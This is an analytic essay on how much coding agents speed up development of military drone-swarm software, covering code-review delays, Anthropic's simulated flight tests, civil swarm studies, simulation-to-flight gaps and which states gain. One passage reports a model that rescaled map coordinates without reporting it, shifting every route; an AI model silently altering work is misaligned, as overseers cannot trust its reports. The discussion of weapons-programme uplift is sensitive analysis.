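Faster coding can move the delay to code review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped largely by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval.

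Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is somewhat reassuring. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, and code that works today can still be hard to maintain.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University found less benefit in a study of more than 700 software companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. They used data up to March 2026 from Jellyfish, a platform that tracks engineering work. After the companies introduced coding agents, their developers submitted 23% more pull requests but did not complete significantly more tasks. The time from submitting a request to merging it rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often.

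These companies may have been at an earlier stage. Agents produced only about 11% of their pull requests, whereas AI had written roughly 90% at the other company by the end. That company took ten months to reach its target and changed its whole review process along the way.

Longer review can offset part of the time saved by faster coding. Suppose the 10.8 months of software work in the 36-month programme consist of 7.2 months of writing and 3.6 months of review. A model that doubles the writing speed cuts the writing to 3.6 months. If review then takes 49% longer, as it did at the companies in the Harvard study, it grows to 5.4 months. The software work then takes 9 months, which is only 1.2 times faster, and the programme takes 34.2 months instead of the 30.6 the formula gives.

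A team can avoid the wait by skipping code review, which is common in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that nobody else reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged pull requests in such projects that a person had written with AI. Small teams like the Russian freelancers may work this way too. A web company can often undo a bad change within minutes, but a swarm team that skips review may only move the delay again, from review to field testing.

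Swarm developers have one advantage over most web companies, because a simulator can check much of their code. They could run every new version through a thousand simulated missions overnight, remove three drones at random from each, and reject any version in which the remaining drones collide. A coding agent can also help write these tests. People would still have to decide what the tests should cover and check that the simulator represents the faults that matter, but they would have less code to read. With good tests, review might delay a swarm programme less than it delayed the companies in these studies.

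### Code that has to run on a drone

The speedup in ordinary software development is a fairly good guide to the speedup in the parts of a swarm programme that run only on the ground. Simulators, operator displays, scripts that search flight logs and programs that compare test runs all resemble what developers write every day. A coding agent can test them immediately, and mistakes do little harm.

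These studies are a much poorer guide to code that runs on the aircraft. The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer support software. Demirer and colleagues note that their data leaves out most software that organisations write for internal use, the category closest to a state's swarm code. The developers in these studies don't usually have to deal with the limits of a small circuit board or with faults that appear only in flight, and a model can't repair a fault that nobody has seen. These differences should make $k$ smaller for onboard code, although the studies can't show by how much.

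The age of the code may matter too. He and colleagues found that AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Free autopilots are large, mature programs, so changing one is more like working on the older projects, while writing a new coordination layer is more like working on the newer ones, at least until it has had a few years of patches. METR's follow-up doesn't show this pattern. Its new recruits came from a mix of projects that included smaller and newer ones, yet they gained less than the returning developers.

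In *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, Chen, Que and colleagues (2025) searched 1,509 GitHub projects that combined drones with language models and kept 56 with a working implementation or prototype. In 71% of those, the model generated control logic or commands for the drone. The researchers also asked 52 drone developers in 15 countries to rate the technology's maturity from 1 to 5. Generating control logic scored 2.51, and planning for several drones scored 2.40, the lowest of the nine tasks.

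Those ratings are about language models that work as part of a drone system, so they don't measure how much time a model saves an engineer writing the software. But the survey suggests that drone developers' wariness is a practical obstacle. About 60% had not started any project that put a language model in a drone system. The most common reason was that their existing methods already met their needs, and 45% of this group cited security risks. Such engineers may take longer than web developers to check a coding agent's work, and that caution is probably justified for flight code.

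A programme's overall $k$ depends mostly on its slowest part. Suppose that a team spends half its coding time on new code, where a model makes it 1.44 times faster, and half on an old autopilot, where the factor is 1.12. The combined factor is

$$k = \frac{1}{0.5/1.44 + 0.5/1.12} \approx 1.26$$

With $f$ at 0.3, the 36-month programme then takes 33.8 months. If a better model cut the time for new code to zero, but the work on the autopilot went no faster than before, the programme would still take about 30 months.

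A commercial model seems to save much less time when the alternative is an open-weight model rather than no model. If an open-weight model gave a $k$ of 1.35 (an invented figure) and a commercial one gave the 1.46 that He and colleagues estimate, switching to the commercial model would save the programme about two and a half weeks with $f$ at 0.3.

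## Whether success in simulation carries over to flying swarms

Faster coding shortens a swarm programme only if the code works on real drones. Coding agents for drone software usually check their work in a simulator, and most public evidence about language models and drones also comes from simulators. A high score in simulation could mean the software is nearly ready to fly, or only that it works under simplified conditions.

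### Anthropic's tests with one simulated drone

In September 2026 Anthropic published three tests of how well models write flight software for a small quadcopter. It tested four of its own Claude models (Opus 5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5) and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each model received a written brief, some basic Python libraries and a simulated quadcopter running Betaflight, a free autopilot. The simulator included wind, sensor noise and images from an onboard camera.

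The model wrote its code, launched the drone and got back the result, the flight path, the sensor log and some camera images, as an engineer would after a test flight. It then edited the code and flew again. It had 12 launches per trial, or 15 in the second task, and each setting had between five and ten trials. Conditions changed from launch to launch so that a model couldn't memorise them, but every model was tested on the same set. The models had no internet access or human help.

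In the first task, the drone had to reach a vehicle. The nine settings differed in how the vehicle moved, what it looked like and what surrounded it. Each model flew five trials of 12 launches in each setting, for a total of 540 flights. In the second task, the drone had to drop weights on a target, and a flight counted as a success if the median miss was under five metres.

| Model | Reaching a vehicle, easiest setting | Reaching a vehicle, all nine settings | Dropping a weight, easiest setting | Dropping a weight, hardest setting |
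|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 20% | Nearly 100% | 28% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% | 92% | 4% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% | Nearly 100% | 7% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 83% | Almost none |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% | 92% | Almost none |

All five models scored close to zero in the hardest settings of the first task. The third task was to fly a route to a destination using a satellite signal that might be unreliable. When the signal was good, every model except Sonnet 5 flew the route and typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. No model succeeded in the hardest setting.

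Opus 5 mostly did better than both Mythos models on these tasks. This weakens the argument that, because no weapons developer used Mythos, the known cases understate how much language models can help. It also means that a company that restricts access only to the model it considers its strongest may leave the most useful one for this work available.

### How to read the percentages

Opus 5's 20% average depends on which settings Anthropic chose. It hit the vehicle on about 48 of its 60 launches in the easiest setting, but on only about one in eight launches across the other eight settings. Nearly all of Kimi K3's few hits also came from the easiest setting. With three easy settings and six hard ones, every model's average would be higher even if its code were no better.

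The success rate in the first task also counts every launch, including early ones that used code the model later fixed. Suppose a model misses on its first four launches, finds the fault and hits on the remaining eight. It scores 67%, the same as a model whose code hits two times out of three throughout. A weapons programme would much prefer the first model, because the programme would keep only the final code. The navigation task avoids this problem, since Anthropic gave each model 12 flights to develop its software and then scored it on five new ones.

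Small differences between models may not mean much. The 12 launches in a trial all come from one line of development, so one bad early decision can make most of them fail. With five trials in a setting, one failed trial can lower a model's success rate by up to 20 percentage points, which is more than the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on the easiest setting. The gap between Opus 5 at 80% and Sonnet 5 at 5% is too large to explain this way.

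Part of Opus 5's advantage seems to have come from ordinary engineering discipline. It changed about 9% of its lines of code between launches, while Mythos Preview changed 25%. It was also the only one to write a small physics model of the drone and test its controller there before using a launch. Such habits would help with almost any software, including swarm coordination. But the drone Opus 5 modelled was itself simulated, and a real drone in gusty air is much harder to model.

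### The claim that the scores are a floor

Anthropic concedes that it ran its tests only in simulation and did not measure uplift directly. It writes that "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware" for engineering that has to work on a battlefield. The simulated graphics were also much simpler than reality, which Anthropic thinks made the first task easier in some ways and harder in others.

Even so, Anthropic argues that the scores are better understood as a floor than a ceiling. A motivated person could search the web, start from existing code, read the flight data and run real-world tests, which Anthropic thinks would fix many of the weaker models' mistakes. It adds that "[f]rontier models clear that floor comfortably on their own."

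This seems right as a claim about the simulator, since an engineer working with Opus 5 would probably beat Opus 5 alone on the same tasks. But the scores may not be a floor for flight outdoors, because the real world adds problems that the simulator leaves out. Code could succeed on 80% of simulated launches and fail on every real one until someone corrected an error in how the simulator modelled the motors.

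The scores don't set a minimum for uplift either, because uplift depends on how well people do without the model, and Anthropic reports no human scores on the drone tasks. In the same publication, it did borrow results from competitive players of a geography game to judge how well models locate photographs. The published results don't show whether a competent control engineer with free software could reach 80% on the easiest setting within 12 launches. If one could, Opus 5 would help that engineer work faster but add little to what they could already do. If most engineers would need a hundred launches, the help would be large.

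The main limitation for swarm software is that every test used a single drone. It never had to decide whether another drone's message was out of date, share out tasks or detect that a neighbour had crashed. Even excellent code for the first task could therefore contribute nothing to coordination. The tests cover work that a swarm programme needs, since each drone has to fly and find its way. The Russian freelancers who used Claude, and who loaded parts of their swarm software onto real circuit boards, also wrote code of this kind.

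### Drone groups in civil research

Civil researchers have tested language models with groups of robots, mostly as operators or planners and less often as programmers. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest success rates. An operator writes a single sentence, such as a request to check whether a house is on fire. A language model picks places to inspect on an old map, software divides them among one to five simulated drones, and a small vision model checks the pictures. The system found the incident in 244 of 255 missions (95.7%).

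In five of the 11 failures, the planning model put no inspection point near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the vision model didn't report it. A mission needed only one reported picture showing the incident to pass. The operator received a median of 37 pictures per mission, and in the wildfire missions typically only 57% of the pictures showed the fire.

In a prototype by Sautenkov and colleagues, language models wrote the code that divides the routes. One model rescaled the map coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route, so the researchers replaced the model's code with a fixed tool. Their 95.7% result is therefore evidence that a model can choose sensible places to search, but not that it can write the code that divides the work.

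It is also debatable whether these drones were a swarm, because each flew its own list of points and the researchers don't describe any drone changing its route in response to what happens to another. The simulation had no wind, batteries or obstacles. Flights took an average of 505 seconds with one drone and 363 with five. Under the researchers' formula, which has the same form as Amdahl's law, adding drones can speed up a flight by a factor of at most 1.52, because each drone still has to fly from the base to the search area and back. The researchers plan to move to physical drones next.

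The researchers say that Claude helped write parts of their study's software and analysis, and that they checked all the results. This is the kind of help that matters for a state programme, but the example is small and they don't estimate how much time it saved.

In a May 2026 preprint, Iannoli and colleagues flew ten simulated drones in clear, stable weather. Besides the coverage and formation missions, they had six models collect readings from four ground sensors and decide whether to water a field. GLM 4.7 completed nine of ten runs, GPT-5.2 completed four, and two models completed none. GPT-5.2 had all the readings in nine runs but often ordered watering when the rule didn't call for it. In the formation mission, with positions only 5 m apart, GPT-5.2 had three collisions in its ten runs and GLM 4.7 had two.

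Iannoli and colleagues' coverage mission shows how much a success rate can depend on the definition of success. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 20% of runs with a planning tool and 100% without it, but the criteria differed. With the tool, every drone had to reach its position, land and switch off. Without it, a run passed if at least one drone took off and later landed inside the target area, with no collisions, so a model could pass without covering the area. They describe the result as better performance without the tool.

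### Models that write the group's code

*GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to a developer's use of a coding agent. A user describes a task, and several language models together work out the constraints, write a Python program for the robots, review it and test it in simulation. Another model suggests corrections based on a video of the result. The researchers ran ten tasks, including flocking, exploration and covering an area, 100 times each in simulation. With o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, 81% of the trials succeeded. In a demonstration, writing the code took about six minutes and putting it on the robots took two.

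GPT-4o's success rate depended heavily on the software around it. On six of the tasks, it succeeded in 74% of trials with GenSwarm, 40% with an earlier method for writing robot code and 31% with a general programming system. The true gap is probably wider, because Ji and colleagues left out trials in which the other two methods produced code that wouldn't run. This supports part of Anthropic's floor argument, since the same model can score much better with better software around it.

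Ji and colleagues also ran generated programs on real ground robots indoors. The robots had no onboard cameras. A motion-capture system tracked them all, and a server sent each robot the positions of whatever was near it. This is a sensible laboratory test of group behaviour, but it removes much of the position error that a drone would face outdoors.

In another experiment, a language model wrote new code while the robots were carrying out their task. Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025), in *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, simulated 25 ground robots and nine flying ones. The robots had to move forward in a square formation but had no program for avoiding obstacles. When the group got stuck, its current leader sent a description of the situation to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and passed the new program to the others. The group got past the obstacles in 17 of 20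 trials.

All three failures happened because the model's new program removed the mechanism that let the leader detect when other robots were stuck, so the rest of the group finished the mission without them. Since the robots near the leader would have looked fine, a developer would catch this only by testing the whole group and checking that every robot arrived. The researchers also gave one demonstration with six real robots, but the two flying ones hung from the ceiling on tethers.

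In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) compared a classical flocking program with a version that consulted a language model as it ran. At every step, each of three simulated birds sent the model three questions, one for each of Reynolds' rules, and moved according to the answers. The model didn't write the flocking code, though people sometimes cite the paper as a comparison of model-written and classical code, as Iannoli and colleagues do. Over 30 trials, the classical program kept the birds together and properly spaced more reliably. The trials took 3.5 seconds of computing in total with the classical program and 1,054 seconds with the language model, about 300 times as long.

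*Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) reports a milder result from a similar approach. Its simulated birds formed cohesive flocks but sometimes took longer to align their headings than birds that followed fixed rules. Neither experiment is a reason to doubt a coding agent, because if an agent writes Reynolds' rules as a normal program, that program runs as fast as one written by a person. No public study seems to have compared flocking code written by a current model with code written by experienced engineers in actual flight.

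### Delay, lost messages, position error and wind

Much of the difference between how a swarm performs in simulation and in flight comes from delay, lost messages, position error and wind. There seem to be no public measurements of how each of these affects code written by language models when it runs on a flying swarm, so some of the examples below use assumed numbers.

Delay can break code that is correct in every other way. The earlier averaging example, in which three drones agreed on a height of 140 m, assumed that each drone acted on current heights. Suppose instead that all the heights it compares, including its own, are $d$ rounds old by the time it moves, because sensing, radio and motors each take time. The heights then settle only if $e$, the fraction of the way that each drone moves towards its neighbours in a round, is small enough:

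$$e < \frac{2}{3}\cos\left(\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}\right)$$

| Age of the heights | Upper limit for e | Result with e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.67 | Settles at 140 m |
| One round old | 0.33 | Settles at 140 m |
| Two rounds old | 0.21 | Swings keep growing |

When the drones use heights that are two rounds old, the same code puts the middle drone at about 86 m after 28 rounds and the other two at about 167 m. A coding agent would report success if it tested the code in a simulator with instant messages or a one-round delay. The fix is easy once someone knows the real delay, but that has to be measured on real radios.

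Lost messages become more of a problem as the group grows. Suppose each drone sends its position ten times a second, 10% of messages get lost at random, and trouble starts when a drone misses three in a row from the same neighbour. With two drones, this happens about once a minute. With 25 drones that each listen to four neighbours, it happens somewhere in the group about once a second. A developer running a short test with two drones might never see a fault that would occur constantly in the swarm. Real losses also tend to come in bursts, for instance when a drone flies behind a tree, so a simulator that drops messages at random will produce too few long gaps.

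Errors in the drones' position estimates add to the error caused by delay. The drones in *UAV-SwarmAgent* cruise at 6 m/s, so a position that is half a second old can be off by 3 m. If each drone's estimate of its own position is also off by 1.5 m, the total error in the distance between two drones can reach 6 m. In the formation that Iannoli and colleagues tested, with 5 m between drones, a neighbour that appeared to be at the right distance could in the worst case be in the same place. Wider spacing solves the problem but makes the formation larger. Each drone can also correct for its neighbours' known speed.

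Some models in Anthropic's tests struggled even with simulated wind. Sonnet 5 could not reliably fly the route in wind, even with a good satellite signal. In the hardest version of the second task, which combined gusts of 2 to 6 m/s with a moving target, only Opus 5 succeeded with any regularity. Those results are for one drone, whereas in a formation a gust reaches some drones before others, and the downdraught from one drone disturbs any drone below it.

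The way a laboratory reports results can also make the gap look smaller. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) covers classical flocking in simulation and on real Crazyflies, which are small research quadcopters. The researchers kept only the data from steady flight, leaving out take-off, landing and the move into position. That is reasonable for comparing how well a flock holds together, but a swarm in service also has to take off and land.

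### One aircraft in both worlds

The closest thing to a direct comparison between simulated and real flights with language models involves one aircraft at a time. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected many models to the same control software and had them direct over 1,000 simulated flights. Of 27 scored trials with real quadcopters, 25 passed. Most of the real tasks were very short, such as moving exactly one metre and landing, and took place in net cages with a safety pilot ready to take over.

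In their clearest comparison, they asked models to take off, hover for about ten seconds and land. In simulation the median hover lasted 8.3 seconds, but only 26 of 110 were within two seconds of the requested time. On real aircraft, where some of the instructions asked for five seconds instead, none of the nine hovers came that close, and they lasted from 2.6 to 41.3 seconds. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute the errors to the models, which had no clock, rather than to the aircraft. The fault also appeared in simulation, but all 110 simulated flights passed because the scoring checked the altitude and the landing but not the duration.

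Real hardware also caused difficulties. One quadcopter had only a short time to launch before heat became a problem, a limit that would not exist in a simulator with no model of heat. DeepSeek v4-pro spent so long reasoning that it missed this window three times. A safety timer cancelled the fourth attempt, on another aircraft, after 40 seconds. The model succeeded on the fifth attempt.

Both faults come from having a model direct the flight. If a coding agent instead writes a program to make a drone hover for ten seconds, the program can use an ordinary timer, and the drone doesn't wait on the launch pad while a model reasons. The results are therefore better evidence about simulators than about how well models help programmers.

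Even switching the simulated autopilot can change a model's score. GPT-5.2 passed 97.4% of a set of missions with ArduPilot but only 82.5% with PX4, the other leading free autopilot. The gap remained after Ramos Silva and Burke fixed a fault in their own software and reran the affected missions. But the ranking of 11 models was similar on both autopilots, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order.

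Real flights are rare in this field. Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed 22 earlier systems that connected language models to drones. They counted 59 pairings of a system with a model family, and only nine involved a real aircraft.

### Early warning or evidence about simulators

Anthropic treats its scores as an early warning. It says that it has already caught people using models for such work, so it doesn't need a simulator to prove the threat, and that the tests show how the models' abilities are developing. Stronger models pass tests that weaker ones fail, and some settings remain unsolved, so the tests can still measure further progress.

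Simulation scores can give an early warning even if the percentages don't hold outdoors, as long as models that score higher in simulation also tend to write better flight software in reality. In a hypothetical case where half of the code that works in the simulator also works outdoors, Opus 5's 80% would become 40% and Kimi K3's 15% would become 7.5%, so Opus 5 would still rank higher. But if the same fault in the simulated motors made both models' code fail outdoors, both would score zero at first and the difference would disappear. Anthropic has published no real flights that would show which case is closer to the truth.

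A sceptic can reasonably say that, until someone flies the code on real drones, the scores are mainly evidence of how it performs in simulators. Changing the settings or making success easier to achieve can change a score even if the model stays the same. Models can also improve at a particular kind of test faster than they improve at the work it represents. For example, a company that trained its models on thousands of simulated flights might see large gains in Anthropic's tests and much smaller ones when real drones fly in wind.

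Still, the sceptical reading explains failures outdoors better than it explains the differences between models. All five models were tested in the same simulator under the same random conditions, and Opus 5 succeeded 16 times as often as Sonnet 5 on the easiest setting of the first task. Some of that difference comes from general skills, such as finding a fault in a flight log and changing one thing at a time. Those skills should also be useful outdoors because the method is the same, although the logs are messier.

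For a state programme, the difficulty of moving from simulation to real flight depends mostly on how many test flights it takes. A team with drones can fly the code, bring the logs back to the model and try again, as the Yemeni rocket cell did within hours of its failed launch. Twelve launches are manageable for a team with one cheap quadcopter, but for a swarm of 20 drones they mean 240 individual flights, and people must recharge, repair and recover the aircraft each time. A model that corrects a fault in four attempts instead of eight could save such a team a good deal of money and range time, even if it never gets the code right in the simulator first.

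The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that newer models are better at writing flight code for one drone, but weak evidence about how soon a team could fly a swarm. The civil studies don't supply the missing evidence, because their highest success rates come from simulated groups, often with fixed tools handling the hardest parts, and they seldom compare a team that has a model with one that doesn't. Ramos Silva and Burke mention MultiUAV-Plat, a benchmark with 1,500 planning tasks for several drones, but it tests how well models plan missions, not how much they help programmers.

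No public test, in simulation or outdoors, seems to have measured how much a general-purpose language model helps people develop software that coordinates a group of drones. Measuring this with Anthropic's simulator would require several drones, simulated radio links with realistic delays and losses, and a comparison group of engineers working without the language model. A company or government may have run such a test privately, since the results would be useful but awkward to publish.

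## Which states gain, given the engineers and models they already have

Without a direct test of uplift, the best way to estimate how much a state gains from a language model is to look at what it would use instead. The Pentagon could turn to another American company if one refused to serve it, but a workshop with two programmers might have no good substitute.

The table compares four kinds of developer. It assumes that no foreign company will sell them access to a closed model, which runs only on servers its maker controls.

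| Developer | Example | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| Leading military power | United States, China | Its own model companies, many engineers, test ranges |
| Middle power with a drone industry | Australia | Start-ups, vehicle factories, soldiers to test with, open-weight models |
| Sanctioned state that relies on small contractors | Russia | Skilled freelancers, stolen software, open-weight models |
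| Non-state group | The rocket cell in Yemen | Free autopilots, its own offline tools, open-weight models if it can run them |

### The four-month lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that holds for flight software, a state cut off from closed models would have tools about four months behind the best closed ones.

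The resulting delay to a weapons programme is much shorter than four months. Suppose a 36-month programme includes 10.8 months of coding and simulation, and the best closed models make that work 1.5 times faster, up from 1.25 times a year earlier. Open-weight models following the same path four months behind would make it about 1.42 times faster. The software work then takes 7.6 months instead of 7.2, so the restriction delays the programme by about 13 days. The same lag causes a longer delay when models improve quickly. If the closed models' speed-up factor had risen by 0.33 in the last four months, the open-weight factor would be 1.17 and the delay would be about two months.

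The lag may be longer for flight code than for general tasks. Kimi K3 scored far below Opus 5 in Anthropic's simulated flights, but Anthropic tested too few older models to convert that gap into months. The lag could also grow if the companies that publish the best open-weight models stopped publishing them.

Restricting closed models therefore most slows developers who can't run a large open-weight model well, and does little to slow a state that can. It also leaves outside observers with less information, because a team that moves to an open-weight model on its own server leaves no records with an AI company. Nearly everything the public knows about the Russian and Yemeni developers comes from Anthropic's records.

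### The Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled swarms

Most public evidence about armed forces and language models concerns models built into a product, such as a component that turns spoken orders into commands. Tenders and patents describe products and seldom mention how engineers wrote the code, so they are little help in judging how much time, if any, coding agents saved.

The largest American example is a $100 million prize contest for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced it on 13 January, with entries due by 25 January. The software has to turn a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to use plain language instead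 of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". The contest has increasingly difficult rounds. A company that fails one is eliminated, and those that do well move straight to follow-on contracts.

The Pentagon chose a joint proposal from SpaceX and xAI for its drone-swarm trial, along with two bids that named OpenAI as a partner. Applied Intuition, whose British arm flew eight quadcopters in Wales, led one of those two bids. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI's model would only translate spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have any authority over targeting.

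Google's bid succeeded too, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, as Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports.

Anthropic entered a drone-swarm contest and lost. According to a Bloomberg story, which NDTV ran as *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, the company proposed using Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet of drones, with people able to monitor and stop the system. The proposal excluded autonomous targeting and weapons decisions. Anthropic also offered to set up a joint research programme on developing and testing autonomous weapons safely.

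Bloomberg could not find out why the Pentagon turned the proposal down, so the rejection isn't evidence that Claude would have done the job badly. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic, but that doesn't explain the rejection, because the Pentagon had chosen OpenAI's partners at least two weeks earlier. Relations were already strained by then, though.

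The contest had no announced winner by 19 November 2026, ten months after it opened. The Pentagon said that day that the programme had advanced, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators were running live tests of whether the entries reduced an operator's workload and could handle different kinds of vehicle. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

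Even good results would be weak evidence that a coding agent helped anyone build the swarm. Translating orders and writing code also carry different risks. DroneDJ (2026) reports that several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate orders, because language models make errors. An error in translating an order can reach the drones within seconds, while a coding agent's error first has to get through review and simulation.

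Any one company's model probably gives the United States little uplift, because the alternatives are so good. Hours after Hegseth's order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its tools on the Pentagon's classified cloud systems. Language models as a class could still help a lot, as they did for the larger state in the two-state example, which saved 50 engineer-years without gaining a new capability. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether contractors' coding slowed down when they gave up Claude.

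The Pentagon also has problems that a coding agent can't solve, such as having bought drones that their makers never designed to work together. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the department's view that capable vehicles alone won't give American forces an advantage. That supports the claim that software lags behind hardware.

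Hegseth decided in September that the Pentagon needed a new organisation. His memorandum sets out a path to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would need a Senate-confirmed four-star officer and possibly new legislation.

### What China has at home

China needs foreign models less than almost any other country because its companies make DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi K3. It also has a large civilian drone industry and is far ahead of the rest of the world in producing batteries (Hosford, 2026, *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*).

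CETC, a major Chinese defence electronics group, claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 of its drones. Its engineers said on state television that the drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal". If real, these capabilities are well beyond anything Western swarm companies have reported. Hosford finds the claim more credible because civilian companies in China have made similar ones. That seems to be weak support, because companies hoping to sell similar products have the same reason to exaggerate.

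Reuters published the best-known review of the Chinese military's use of language models in October 2025, which NDTV also ran as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. It examined hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and found a dozen tenders from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Two dozen tenders and patents involved AI that would help drones recognise and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention.

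The document closest to swarm control software was a patent filing from Beihang University, known for its military aviation research. It describes using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against small, slow, low-flying aircraft. The model seems to be part of the swarm's decision-making rather than a tool for the engineers who program it. Reuters cautions that patents don't necessarily describe working technology, and it could not establish whether all the products in the records existed.

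Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same task would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify these claims.

Both figures look odd. The human planners would have to assess one scenario every 17 seconds for two days without a break, which is too fast for any staff to do carefully. The system would have to assess 208 scenarios a second, so a language model is unlikely to have reasoned through them one at a time. An ordinary simulation may have run the scenarios while DeepSeek prepared them or summarised the results. In that case, most of the 3,600-fold speed-up would have come from conventional computing.

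*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so even a hundred such notices would be about one in 45,000. Many of the others must be for ordinary supplies, though, and secret contracts may not appear at all. The Jamestown and Reuters studies are not fully independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters an early copy. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders that Cheung had seen.

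The most relevant evidence on software development in Cheung and Lau is a 2025 remark by a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who had worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighters. He said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential to provide new methods for aeronautical research. This is a rare public statement that weapons engineers in a state programme use a language model in their own work. But the team could have been using it for anything from flight simulation to summarising papers, and he did not praise any specific result.

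CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also studied the PLA's requests for AI systems. Most requests had relatively small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which CSET takes as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes. CSET found that the PLA wants AI to support military decisions partly because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps. If so, the PLA is trying to make up for a shortage of good commanders, which is a different problem from the shortage of engineers that a coding agent would help with.

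Foreign models may still help, even in China. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a security company's study of Chinese military intelligence, judges it very likely that the PLA and the defence industry have built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as on Chinese ones. One group of researchers adapted a version of Meta's Llama to analyse public information. No company could have cut off their access, because Llama is an open-weight model.

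Claude is a better test because it is closed. The Chinese developer of military software ran its own model alongside Claude, so it presumably found Claude better for at least some tasks.

### Usefulness, fashion and political signals

Some people conclude from China's adoption of DeepSeek that the PLA is buying the model because it works. Others conclude instead that officials want to be seen using a celebrated Chinese product, and that contractors name it in their proposals to please them.

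Some evidence supports the first view, that the PLA's interest in DeepSeek is serious. DeepSeek notices became more frequent during 2025 and kept appearing in new military applications. The strongest evidence may be criticism from within the PLA, since people who are only following a fashion seldom test a product closely enough to find its faults. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy thought that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous vehicles and that V3 sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice. Defence research institutes that evaluated the models found that response times fluctuated and that results were hard to reproduce on a strained network.

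The twelve-to-one imbalance in tenders between DeepSeek and Qwen supports the second view, because quality alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between two leading Chinese models. Contractors may have found DeepSeek easier to run on Huawei's chips, which could explain some of the gap, but politics mattered too. Communist Party officials promoted a DeepSeek-powered vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco as an early success, and Chinese writers present the model as a victory for "algorithmic sovereignty", or independence from foreign AI. Cheung and Lau observe that an endorsement from a famous aircraft designer carries rhetorical weight inside the PLA, which makes the Shenyang remark somewhat weaker evidence that the model helped.

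Recorded Future warns that developers and sellers of such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well the tools work and play down their faults. This applies to the Xi'an researchers as well as to contractors. It applies less to the academy's critics, who had no product to defend, although experts who prefer a rival system can also exaggerate.

A sensible buyer would use small, short contracts to find out whether something works, so these contracts show that the PLA expected DeepSeek might be useful. Second contracts would be better evidence, because an office that paid for one after using the first tool presumably found it worth having. Contracts of three to six months from 2025 have probably ended by now, but no public study seems to have counted how many offices bought a second.

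Politics affects which models the United States uses, too. Hegseth's order against Anthropic followed a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, not a finding that Claude wrote bad code. Someone who counted the Pentagon's contracts before and after the order might wrongly conclude that Claude had become less useful. In both China and the United States, purchases are a poor measure of how much models help weapons programmes, and engineers' quiet use of coding agents could matter more than anything in the tenders.

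### A middle power with a drone industry

The Australian Army is acquiring 211 Boxer armoured vehicles, most of them built near Brisbane. Breaker Industries, a three-year-old company in Sydney, is working with the manufacturer on software that lets a Boxer's commander direct drones by voice. In a demonstration, a soldier with less than 30 minutes of training controlled a swarm through the vehicle's standard headset while doing normal crew duties, according to Defense News' *New human-machine interface will help Boxer punch above its weight* (2026). The article doesn't report how many drones flew, whether they adjusted to one another, or which language model, if any, the software uses.

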